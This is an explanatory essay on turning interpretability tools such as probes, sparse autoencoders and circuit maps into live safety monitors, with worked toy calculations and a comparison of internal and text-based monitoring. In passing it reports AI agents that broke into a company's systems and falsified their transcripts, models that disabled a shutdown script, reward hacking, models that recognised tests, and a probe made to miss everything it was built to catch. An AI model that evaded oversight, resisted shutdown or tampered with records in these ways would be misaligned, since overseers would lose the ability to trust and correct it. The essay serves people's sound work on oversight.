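# Using Interpretability Tools Built for Research as Safety Controls

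## What dictionaries, probes and circuits are, and what a safety control must do

Interpretability research studies the computations inside AI models, whereas ordinary testing covers only inputs and outputs. Researchers have built several tools to do this for language models. A probe is a small classifier that detects a property from a model's internal numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites those numbers as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. A circuit map shows which internal parts combine to produce a behaviour. Steering changes the internal numbers while the model runs to see how the output changes.

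Developers now also want to use such tools as safety controls, which are components of a running system that flag, block or change model behaviour to prevent harm. A researcher can throw out an odd result and run the experiment again, but an operator has to decide what to do about each request as it comes in, perhaps millions of times a day, and often never learns whether the decision was right.

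### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, each layer adds its output to the vector it received, so information from early layers can persist into later ones. Real activations have thousands of entries, but a toy model with three can show how the tools work. Suppose a user asks how to open the neighbours' door lock while they are away, and the middle layer's activation at the last token of this prompt is x = (3, 4, 2).

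A linear probe turns this vector into a single number:

score = w · x + b

The weights w have one entry for each entry of x. The dot product w · x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and b is a constant. To find w and b, someone collects texts with and without the property of interest, runs the model on them, saves the activations and fits the weights so that the two groups get different scores. Suppose this procedure, applied to requests for help with break-ins, gave w = (1, 0, 1) and b = −4. The score is then 3 + 0 + 2 − 4 = 1. Most probes pass the score through the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), which converts it to a number between 0 and 1, here 0.73. How far this number can be trusted as a probability depends on how closely the training texts match the texts the probe is later used on. A real prompt has many tokens, so a probe needs a rule for combining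 their scores.

Researchers mostly use probes to find where in a model a piece of information is available. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists several proper uses of probes, including comparing layers, auditing a model for sensitive information and suggesting hypotheses for later experiments.

### Sparse autoencoders and features

A probe is trained on labelled examples to detect one property that someone chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions without labels. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the activation has entries, and the SAE represents each activation as a sum of a few of them. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer model because its individual neurons were hard to interpret. One neuron, for example, responded to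 academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They hoped that each direction in the dictionary would stand for one thing.

An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes how active each entry, or feature, is:

f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + c_i)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, e_i is the feature's list of encoder weights and c_i is its bias. The list of all the f_i is the sparse code, since most of them are zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code, with one direction d_i for each feature and a constant vector b_dec:

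x̂ = b_dec + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over a large collection of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f_1 + f_2 + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes feature activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, so the SAE keeps a feature active only if it improves the reconstruction enough. This form assumes the directions have length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the f_i and lengthening the d_i. Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways, for example by keeping only the k largest values.

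Here is a dictionary of four features for the toy model, with b_dec set to zero. The last column gives each feature's activity on the lock prompt.

| Feature and label | Encoder weights e | Bias c | Direction d | Activity f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, recipes | (1, −1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 2, court cases | (−1, 1, 0) | −1 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| 3, requests for instructions | (0, 0, 1) | −1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
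| 4, locks and break-ins | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 |

The reconstruction is 1 × (0, 0, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 1). It differs from the true activation by 1 in the last entry, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.6.

Real dictionaries are far larger, and they also reconstruct activations incompletely. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On a typical token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they were never active over ten million tokens.

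A person or another language model then labels a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active and writing down what they have in common. The label is therefore a hypothesis, based mainly on the texts that activate the feature most strongly. That is often enough for research, because a labelled dictionary lets someone browse what a model represents without knowing in advance what to look for, and pick out candidates for experiments.

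### Steering and circuits

The simplest of those experiments is to change the activation and let the model carry on from there. Steering adds a multiple of some direction v:

x′ = x + αv

The number α sets the strength and sign of the change. With α = −5 and the direction of the feature for locks and break-ins, x′ = (3, 4, 2) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0, 0, 2), which removes that feature's contribution. A positive α would have strengthened it. Researchers also "clamp" features, holding them at a chosen value whatever the input. To clamp feature i at k, they add (k − f_i) d_i. The direction can come from a dictionary, but it can also be the weight vector of a probe, or the difference between the average activations on two sets of texts, such as prompts that a model refuses and prompts that it answers.

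Steering the activation lowers the toy probe's score from 1 to −2. The model's answer may also change, depending on what the later layers do with the vector, and the experiment tests whether it does. For instance, when Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

A circuit is the part of a model's network of computations that produces a particular behaviour. It consists of components or features and the links through which they affect one another. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and switched off active features one at a time. The five features whose removal most reduced the likelihood of the correct answer, Sacramento, related to Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the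 Los Angeles Lakers. In a full circuit map, these features would be the nodes, and the map would also show the links between them, such as how strongly the feature for the player affects the feature for the team. Some circuit maps explain one answer to one prompt, as this one would, while others identify the components that are enough to reproduce a skill across a set of test questions.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that redundant pathways can produce the same effect, so finding one circuit that produces a behaviour does not rule out others. A missed circuit leaves a researcher's explanation incomplete. It also means that an operator who disables or watches only the known circuit may fail to prevent or detect the behaviour.

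### Information that is present and information that is used

An accurate probe shows that a property can be recovered from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treated this as a main limitation of the method and noted that early work had largely assumed that the model used the information.

The toy model shows how the two can come apart. Suppose its later layers decide whether to refuse a request by looking only at the second entry of the activation. The probe's weights are (1, 0, 1), so they ignore that entry. Now remove from x everything the probe responds to, by subtracting its projection onto w:

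x − (w · x / w · w) w = (3, 4, 2) − 2.5 × (1, 0, 1) = (0.5, 4, −0.5)

Since w · x is now zero, the probe's output can no longer distinguish this prompt from any other. The second entry is still 4, and the model refuses or complies exactly as before. The probe had classified the prompt correctly using information that the model's decision did not depend on. This procedure is called amnesic probing. Barez and colleagues warn that in real models, unchanged behaviour does not prove the information is unused, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

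Information can end up in activations by accident. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that, in experiments with synthetic data, probes recovered a property with accuracy well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the model's task.

A newer paper, *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), tests whether the features a truth probe reads also affect the answers of a current kind of model. The team gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, factual statements and an instruction to answer deceptively. They ranked the features of an SAE in two ways: by how closely each feature's direction matches the probe's weights, and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to the feature. The two lists overlapped by about 12%. The team then deleted groups of 16 features. Deleting features that ranked high on both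 lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features. Deleting 54 shared features flipped 27%. Deleting the features that ranked high only for the probe mostly changed the probe's own score. The flips did not make the model honest, since 86 of 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False" regardless of the facts.

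Part of the mismatch comes from ranking features by geometry alone. In the toy dictionary, the recipes feature lines up with the probe's weights better than the locks and break-ins feature does (1 against 0.6), but it adds nothing to the score on the lock prompt because it is not active there. The locks and break-ins feature adds 5 × 0.6 = 3, the requests for instructions feature adds 1, and the part of the activation that the dictionary failed to reconstruct adds another 1. Adding b = −4 to this total of 5 gives the score of 1 again. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account in choosing features, deleting the chosen ones flipped 17.6% of answers, against 6.1% for the features ranked highest by geometry alone. This result comes from one probe and one narrow task, but *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found a similar separation in two smaller models, where the features behind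 the probe score were largely different from those behind the generated text.

Labelled features have the same problem. On the Kobe Bryant sentence, the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active across the prompt, and the California feature was the 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten that mattered most for the answer, Sacramento. The labels of the most active features would have given a poor account of how the model reached that answer.

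Whether it matters that the model uses the information a probe detects depends on the control's job. To flag a request for help with a break-in, a probe only needs the activations to carry that information reliably on the inputs that will arrive. The model's use of the information matters when the operator wants to change behaviour by editing a direction, or to conclude that the model itself has no bad intent because a monitor raises no flags. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that probes should serve only to generate hypotheses about which components are causally linked to a concept. That is sound advice for explaining a model, but it would rule out uses of probes that don't depend on an explanation.

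### Counting a monitor's errors

A detector produces scores, and somebody has to decide which scores should trigger an alarm. Here are ten prompts with scores from the toy probe.

| Prompt | In truth | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novelist asks how a burglar picks a lock | harmless | 0.95 |
| Which tools will get me into the shop on the corner at night? | harmful | 0.90 |
| Opening the neighbours' lock while they are away | harmful | 0.73 |
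| Silencing somebody else's alarm | harmful | 0.60 |
| Locked out of one's own flat | harmless | 0.50 |
| Plan for a break-in, worded as a riddle | harmful | 0.40 |
| Which lock to buy | harmless | 0.30 |
| Summary of a burglary trial | harmless | 0.20 |
| Soup recipe | harmless | 0.10 |
| Translation of a menu | harmless | 0.05 |

The threshold is the score at or above which the monitor flags an input. At a threshold of 0.55, it flags three of the four harmful prompts and one of the six harmless ones, the novelist's. The false-negative rate is therefore 1/4, or 25%, and the false-positive rate is 1/6, or 17%. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 catches every harmful prompt, but the monitor then also flags the prompt from the person locked out of their own flat, which doubles the false-positive rate to 33%.

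Research papers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. The table gives 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. The harmful prompt scores higher in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 19/24, or about 0.79. A perfect ranking would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5.

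AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but it can hide how few cases a detector catches at a false-alarm rate the operator can accept. If the operator of the toy monitor tolerates no false alarms, the threshold has to go above 0.95 because of the novelist, and the monitor then catches nothing. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar result for a probe meant to predict whether an AI agent would carry out a malicious instruction it had just read, hidden in a tool's output. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold set in advance for a 5% false-alarm budget, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction on at least one of ten attempts. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% to 20% on the test data. Gao had planned for 40 such cases, so the exact numbers deserve some caution, but two missing cases are unlikely to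 explain the gap between the probe's high AUROC and its poor performance as an alarm.

### What a control needs that a research tool does not

First, a safety control needs a fixed threshold, chosen before deployment on data other than the training set, with regard to how much each kind of error matters. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind did this for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team picked the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. They chose these weights because attacks are very rare and they wanted almost never to flag an ordinary user. Another operator could defend different weights, but somebody has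 to choose them, because the probe's training doesn't determine them.

A monitor's error rates also have to be known on real traffic because, when harmful prompts are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose 100 of a million daily prompts are harmful, and a monitor catches all 100 with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in a hundred is right. The problem is worse for agents because a monitor can raise a false alarm at many points in a single task. Gao calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per step gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten steps, if the steps are independent. To certify with 95% confidence that a threshold's false-alarm rate is at most 5%, Gao's method needs at least 59 independent harmless cases, and the same formula gives 299 for a rate of 1%. Those cases don't measure how many attacks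 the monitor would catch, and they help only if they resemble future traffic.

A safety control must also be fast, which is much easier for probes than for circuits. A probe works on activations that the model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of theirs at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of using a language model as the classifier. Barez and colleagues sketch a circuit-based monitor that would break each token's activations into features, trace how these affect one another, and have a second model inspect the result. In their worked example, the system would pause the reply if features for explosives were feeding features for a chemical ingredient. All of these steps would have to finish before the next token came out.

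A flag also needs an action tied to it. The system might refuse, pass the case to a slower and better monitor, alert a reviewer or log the event, and the tolerable number of false alarms depends on the action. If the flag is wrong, a second check by another model does little harm, but a blocked account can make a legitimate user lose a day's work. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) draws monitoring guidelines from ISO, NIST and European Union texts, which call for documented tolerances for false alarms and missed cases, automated alerts and set escalation routes.

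Finally, someone has to maintain a safety control. A research artifact is finished when the paper comes out, but a monitor keeps running while users and models change, and it can stop working without any visible sign. Barez and colleagues give the example of a steering vector, which raises no error when it stops having an effect. Reviewing only the alarms reveals false ones but not attacks that raised no alarm, so *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) recommends also checking a sample of unflagged cases and using the results of both reviews to recalibrate.

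### Three degrees of reuse

"Using interpretability for safety" can mean quite different things, depending on how much of the research product ends up in the control.

An operator can use a dictionary as it stands. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on security vulnerabilities in code. An operator could set a cutoff and raise an alarm whenever the feature's activation exceeds it. Bricken and colleagues had already named this kind of monitoring as a possible benefit of a good dictionary. The mechanism is very close to a probe, since the encoder formula for a single feature is also a dot product plus a constant. But the feature's weights were trained to reconstruct activations, not to separate dangerous code from safe code.

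Such an alarm has no known miss rate. For a few features with simple interpretations, Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate about a thousand examples per feature, and when a feature was strongly active, its concept was nearly always present. They had much more trouble measuring how reliably a feature becomes active when its concept is present. A dictionary may also have no feature for the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. They wrote that their work did not show any feature to be useful for safety.

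A second possibility is to keep the dictionary and use labelled texts to train a classifier on its features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran labelled texts through existing SAEs, compared each feature's average activity on the two classes, and trained a classifier on only the 16 or 128 features that differed most. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, reports preliminary work at Anthropic on a similar approach. Labels let developers measure the classifier's errors and set a threshold, and its inputs still have readable names. However, in the tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, ordinary classifiers on the raw activations did as well or better on average.

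An operator can also borrow only the technique and train a new tool with it. Kramár and colleagues trained new probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using attack prompts labelled by security experts and ordinary user traffic with personal information removed. Their findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini for its users. The idea that a small classifier on activations can detect such prompts with little compute came from interpretability research, but the weights, data and threshold were made for the job. The Gemini probes are therefore good evidence for purpose-trained probes, but they give no particular reason to expect that a feature from an existing dictionary would make a good alarm.

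## Three views on using research tools as safety controls

Developers disagree about how much to rely on interpretability for monitoring. Some want to monitor models' activations in live systems now. Others would keep dictionaries and circuits for research and build each control separately for its task. A third group expects to rely mostly on monitors that read text, including assessments a model writes of its own conversations. They disagree partly because some are mainly concerned with models that misbehave and others with users who misuse them.

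### Running internal monitors now

The case for internal monitors starts from a problem with the main alternative, which is to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that most leading models write out before they answer or act. A model can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so on a hard problem it has to write down intermediate results and use them in later steps. A monitor that reads this text can detect a harmful plan before the model carries it out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommended investing in such monitoring alongside other methods, but warned that the opportunity might be fragile.

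The ability to monitor a model's written reasoning could be lost in several ways. A more capable model can do more of its reasoning inside its layers and needs to write less of it down. Developers may also train the reasoning itself, for example by rewarding good steps as well as good answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) accepts that this could improve safety and might even be the right choice, but says the reasoning would reveal less. Future designs could also pass vectors instead of words from one reasoning step to the next. *Loss of Oversight* (2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records disagreement among its experts about whether such designs will become dominant.

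UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. The primer warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a technical report published the same day, reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are already weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The primer's definition covers every kind of evidence, so it doesn't favour activations over text, but an operator who relies on one kind has a problem when that kind gets worse.

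Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities partly for this reason. It used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains that the team now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey thinks these developments make it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

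The team has other reasons too. After an AI system has attacked real computers or tried to cover up a forbidden action, people want to know what happened inside the model when it acted and what in its situation drove the decision. Lindsey regards these as natural questions for interpretability. Such an investigation can take days and doesn't need a threshold, so it supports using research tools for research at least as much as for live monitoring.

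Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, argues more directly for using probes in practice. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) deals with agents that get a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting a bug or copying a remembered solution. Agents produce far more text than people can review, and the company considers a second language model too slow and expensive to judge all of it. A probe can raise an alarm during a run, so that an operator can pause it. Developers could also use the probe's scores to find the faulty tests and impossible tasks that encourage cheating, and fix them before training continues. Goodfire reports that its probes also caught cases that monitors of the agents' written reasoning missed.

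Text is also less reliable if an agent can tamper with it. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henry, who builds probes, notes in the blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026) that outside investigators worked mainly from the agents' transcripts. The agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete those transcripts, and had made small falsifications in some of them. The main model was no longer available for questioning, and nothing in the published reports suggests that anyone examined its activations. Editing a transcript does not in itself change a model's activations. Henry argues that a model has to represent a concept before it can act on it or avoid it, and that researchers can at least sometimes read the representation.

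This is a good argument for looking for internal signals, but a weaker one for trusting a particular monitor. A probe can miss information that is present, especially on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Activations can also be manipulated. Henry cites an experiment in which researchers with access to the probe, or with control over the model's training, made the probe miss everything it was meant to catch. If written reasoning becomes less informative, a good internal monitor becomes more valuable but no easier to build.

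### Research tools for discovery, separate controls for deployment

Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to a different conclusion after spending much of 2024 on SAEs. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against, so researchers had measured progress by how accurately and sparsely dictionaries reconstructed activations. But they could not say how low the error had to be for a given use.

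In a research update of March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried a more practical test. They compared SAEs with well-made ordinary methods at detecting harmful requests disguised in unfamiliar ways. They chose this task because it can be described without mentioning interpretability, and because they thought SAEs might have an advantage. A classifier that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns than one that uses every number in the activation. But ordinary linear probes did better than the SAEs. Other groups also got disappointing results when they used SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them, and the DeepMind team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

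The team could not tell why the dictionaries had done worse. They may have learned the relevant concepts badly, or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent for them to capture. What counts as harmful also depends partly on the values of the people who label the examples. SAE training uses no such labels, but a developer can put this judgement into a monitor directly by collecting examples of what an operator's rules forbid and allow. That is a reason to start with the examples when building a control, whichever explanation is right.

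Dictionaries are more useful when nobody knows yet what to look for. In an early version of the DeepMind data, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts appeared to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have scored well by learning punctuation. The team corrected this before training the final classifiers, which presumably helped the ordinary probes too. Simpler methods might also have found the flaw, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. Still, a research tool can improve a safety control this way without becoming part of it, and the tool's error rates then matter much less.

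In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) extended this reasoning to their team's whole research programme. They had come to see complete reverse-engineering of a model as one bet among several, and wanted most new work to start from a concrete safety goal. They recommended that researchers pick a task on today's models that tracks the goal and gives measurable feedback, then try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the chain of thought, steering and probing, and turn to more complicated methods only if these fail. They would welcome a complicated method that did better on the task, but wouldn't count lower reconstruction error as success.

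One of their investigations shows why they prefer this order. Some models disabled a script that was due to shut them down, even when the prompt asked them to allow the shutdown. The team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and found that the model was confused because it could not both finish its maths problems and comply with the shutdown. When a new prompt made clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The researchers got their answer without looking at any activations, and they no longer think that methods which look inside a model are inherently more rigorous.

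Nanda and colleagues also give an example in which using a model's internals was worthwhile. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did very well in Anthropic's alignment tests, but it often recognised them as tests. When Lindsey's team steered against directions associated with this recognition, some of the misbehaviour returned. According to Nanda and colleagues, the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. Lindsey's team did the steering in an audit before release, where a side effect can spoil a test result but doesn't reach a customer.

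A method can do well on a test task and still fail at the real job. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions in a model's reasoning. It would score very well on a benchmark made of such admissions but miss strategic deception. They recommend looking hard for these gaps, for instance by trying the method on data from another source. This advice matters for any monitor trained on misbehaviour that its makers had to invent.

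In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that major discoveries rarely come with a plan for their use, and that demanding a plan steers researchers away from such discoveries. Lindsey's team also works more freely than the programme recommends, exploring first and using objective tasks mainly as a check at the end. The objection is serious if the aim is to understand neural networks, but it doesn't help someone who wants to deploy a monitor. A monitor has a specific task from the start, so its builder can test whether something simpler does it better.

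### Letting monitors that read text carry the main load

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built by Anthropic's safeguards team that uses neither a dictionary nor a probe. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the type of harm, how high a priority human reviewers should give it and whether Claude refused. It adds one sentence on what led to the assessment.

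This monitor's main attraction is that it should improve whenever the model does, because the same model holds the conversation and assesses it. The assessment also takes little compute. As the system generates a reply, it stores intermediate results for every token of the conversation in the KV cache. Self-assessment reuses these results, so the model only has to process a short instruction and write a few more tokens. Goodfire's objection to the compute needed for a second language model therefore doesn't apply here, though a probe would probably use even less.

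A text monitor can also give a reason for a flag, whereas a probe gives only a number. Like a chain of thought, the reason may not accurately describe how the model reached its verdict, but a reviewer can check it against the conversation. The monitor can also describe a kind of harm that nobody had thought to make a category for. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that their other methods had missed, and has helped them improve their other classifiers.

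Separate text monitors can also improve. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026), from OpenAI, found that monitors which read an agent's reasoning do better than those which see only its actions. Giving a weak monitor more computation makes it better at watching a stronger agent, especially if it can read the agent's reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions helps too. A developer can replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at greater length. The smaller model has similar ability and gives monitors more to read, but it costs more to run. Supporters of text monitors can therefore accept that written reasoning is under pressure and still argue that developers have ways to counter that pressure.

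Text is also a common format, so a monitor that reads prompts, replies and tool calls can in principle watch any model, including one from another company that doesn't give access to activations. A probe works only on the model whose activations it was trained on. Self-assessment is harder to move to a new model than a separate text monitor is, because the model is its own assessor. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), Anthropic trained Claude to assess itself in two stages, first on example assessments from a stronger model and then by reinforcement learning. A new model would presumably need similar training.

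The Hugging Face break-in can also serve as evidence for this side. In a passage Henry quotes, OpenAI writes that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. This is the company's own judgement about something that didn't happen. If it is right, the problem was that the monitor wasn't running, and an internal monitor that nobody had switched on would have been no better.

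Self-assessment has limits. Ifeng reports that Anthropic runs it in the background and groups the flags by customer organisation, because it performed poorly as a live filter. An immediate block shows an attacker which message triggered it, so they can try another wording. A model usually has no obvious reason to hide anything when it assesses a user's request, but a model that misbehaves on its own account might also misreport what it did. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) notes that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies, and that developers often build them from their own internal models. It calls for independent evaluators to check whether such monitors are trustworthy, cover every deployment, and would detect a rogue agent.

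Zhang and colleagues call self-assessment an additional layer of defence. They do not go as far as saying that text monitors should do most of the monitoring, although that is how companies already watch their agents.

### Where the views fit together

Much of the apparent conflict arises because these views address different problems, and each could be right about its own. Lindsey and Goodfire are mostly concerned with a model's own hidden misbehaviour, and Zhang and colleagues with misuse. Declining monitorability is a much smaller problem for a monitor that looks for misuse than for one that looks for hidden misbehaviour. A user's request for help with a cyberattack is in the prompt, however little reasoning the model writes down.

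The people who want internal monitors now also agree with the DeepMind team more than their slogans suggest. Goodfire found its signal for reward hacking by comparing average activations on simple, specially written code examples. It built a new tool with a technique from interpretability research, which is what pragmatists would recommend. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much evidence to require before deploying a probe. Someone who thinks that models' written reasoning is deteriorating quickly may want to deploy a promising probe and improve it in use, while a pragmatist will first want to see it beat a strong baseline on the task.

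Large companies don't have to choose. Anthropic employs both Lindsey's team and the safeguards team. At Google DeepMind, Kramár and Engels worked on the Gemini probes and also put their names to the pragmatic programme. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that checks internal traffic with activation probes, then a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and finally people. Nanda, in a passage Henry quotes, defends interpretability as one layer among several, which can miss a lot and still add value if it has some signal and its errors are not too similar to the other layers'.

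Some tools don't fit clearly on either side. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, much as it does for an SAE, but the intermediate code is ordinary text. Anthropic used the method in a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, and it turned up cases in which the model appeared to treat a situation as a test without saying so. The researchers then checked these findings by other means. Internal evidence can therefore come with a readable explanation, but so far the tool has been used for investigation rather than as an alarm.

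### Five questions that divide them

**Do dictionary features work as detectors?** Live internal monitoring could rely on probes alone, but dictionary features that worked as detectors would help it a great deal, because they could supply alarms for kinds of misbehaviour of which developers have few examples. Those who take the pragmatic view expect a purpose-trained probe to usually detect better wherever good labelled examples exist. They would need to revise their advice to keep dictionaries for discovery if existing features regularly caught more than such probes at the same false-positive rate. Those who favour monitoring text need only show that any advantage of features over text monitors is too small to justify the work of training and labelling a dictionary.

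**What happens when a probe meets inputs unlike its training data?** Failures on such inputs would weaken the case for deploying now more than the other two views. Developers often train probes on invented or simplified examples, but the probes have to keep working on real agents, long conversations and new attacks. The pragmatic view allows for failures as long as testing reveals them before deployment and better data fixes them. The case for giving text monitors the main role depends on their handling unfamiliar inputs better than probes do, presumably because a language model can apply broad knowledge to each case.

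**Do internal monitors and text classifiers fail differently?** Suppose a text monitor misses 10 of 100 attacks and a probe misses 20. If the probe catches 8 of the 10 that the text monitor missed, the pair misses only 2. If it catches none of them, the pair still misses 10, and the probe adds only false alarms. Supporters of internal monitors need something like the first case, particularly for behaviour that never shows up in text. Under the pragmatic view, developers must measure how much the two monitors' misses overlap on the actual task before paying for both. The case for relying mainly on text is strongest if probes catch few additional attacks, or if they mainly save money by screening out easy cases.

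**Can features and circuits change behaviour safely?** An operator can accept every argument for internal monitoring and still refuse to edit activations in a live system. Goodfire's proposals to pause a run or repair a faulty test don't require this. Operators who do want to edit activations need interventions that stop the harmful behaviour and leave the model's other abilities intact. Pragmatists would also compare these interventions with a better prompt or more training. An operator who relies on text monitors doesn't need steering if refusals, blocks and human review are enough.

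After a model update, an old probe may produce meaningless scores, because the new model can represent the same information in different directions. Developers who release models often can therefore use live internal monitoring only if they can retrain and retest their probes quickly enough for each release. On the pragmatic view, they should keep the labelled examples and tests and use them to rebuild the probe. Text monitors have the advantage if they carry over to new models with little work. That is more plausible for a separate monitor than for self-assessment, where an update replaces the monitor along with the model. Even a separate monitor may need a new threshold if the new model writes differently.

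## Do dictionary features work as detectors?

Many researchers hoped that a classifier trained on a few dictionary features would learn fewer spurious correlations, which are patterns that separate the training examples only by accident. It might do no better than an ordinary probe on familiar inputs, but it should be more accurate when the inputs change. To test this, researchers compare a feature classifier, which takes SAE feature activations as input, with a raw probe, which takes the model's activation directly.

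### An encouraging first test

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic compared classifiers built on dictionary features with probes on raw activations at separating harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other synthetic sets and one set written by people. When they used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, a step called max-pooling, the feature classifiers did as well as the raw probes on the synthetic sets, or slightly better.

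The most promising result came from a test set that the team had translated into other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded in formats such as base64. On this set, the feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the raw probe. In one example, a student asked about recovery from pneumonia. The raw probe's label changed depending on whether the question was in full sentences or text-message shorthand, while the feature classifier labelled both versions harmless.

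On the prompts written by people, however, raw probes did slightly better, and those prompts are probably the closest to what a deployed monitor would see. The team had also trained the dictionaries on extra biology text rather than taking them ready-made from research, and this improved the results on every test set except the human-written one. Bricken and colleagues thought raw activations might be the better choice where accuracy matters most.

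### Harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a more demanding test in 2025. They tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using the model's layer 20 activations. A prompt counted as harmful if the user was asking for something harmful, whether or not the model refused. The team trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different sources and were disguised in different ways.

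| | Training set | Unfamiliar set |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful requests) and Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | AdvBench (harmful requests), prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and internal chat data |
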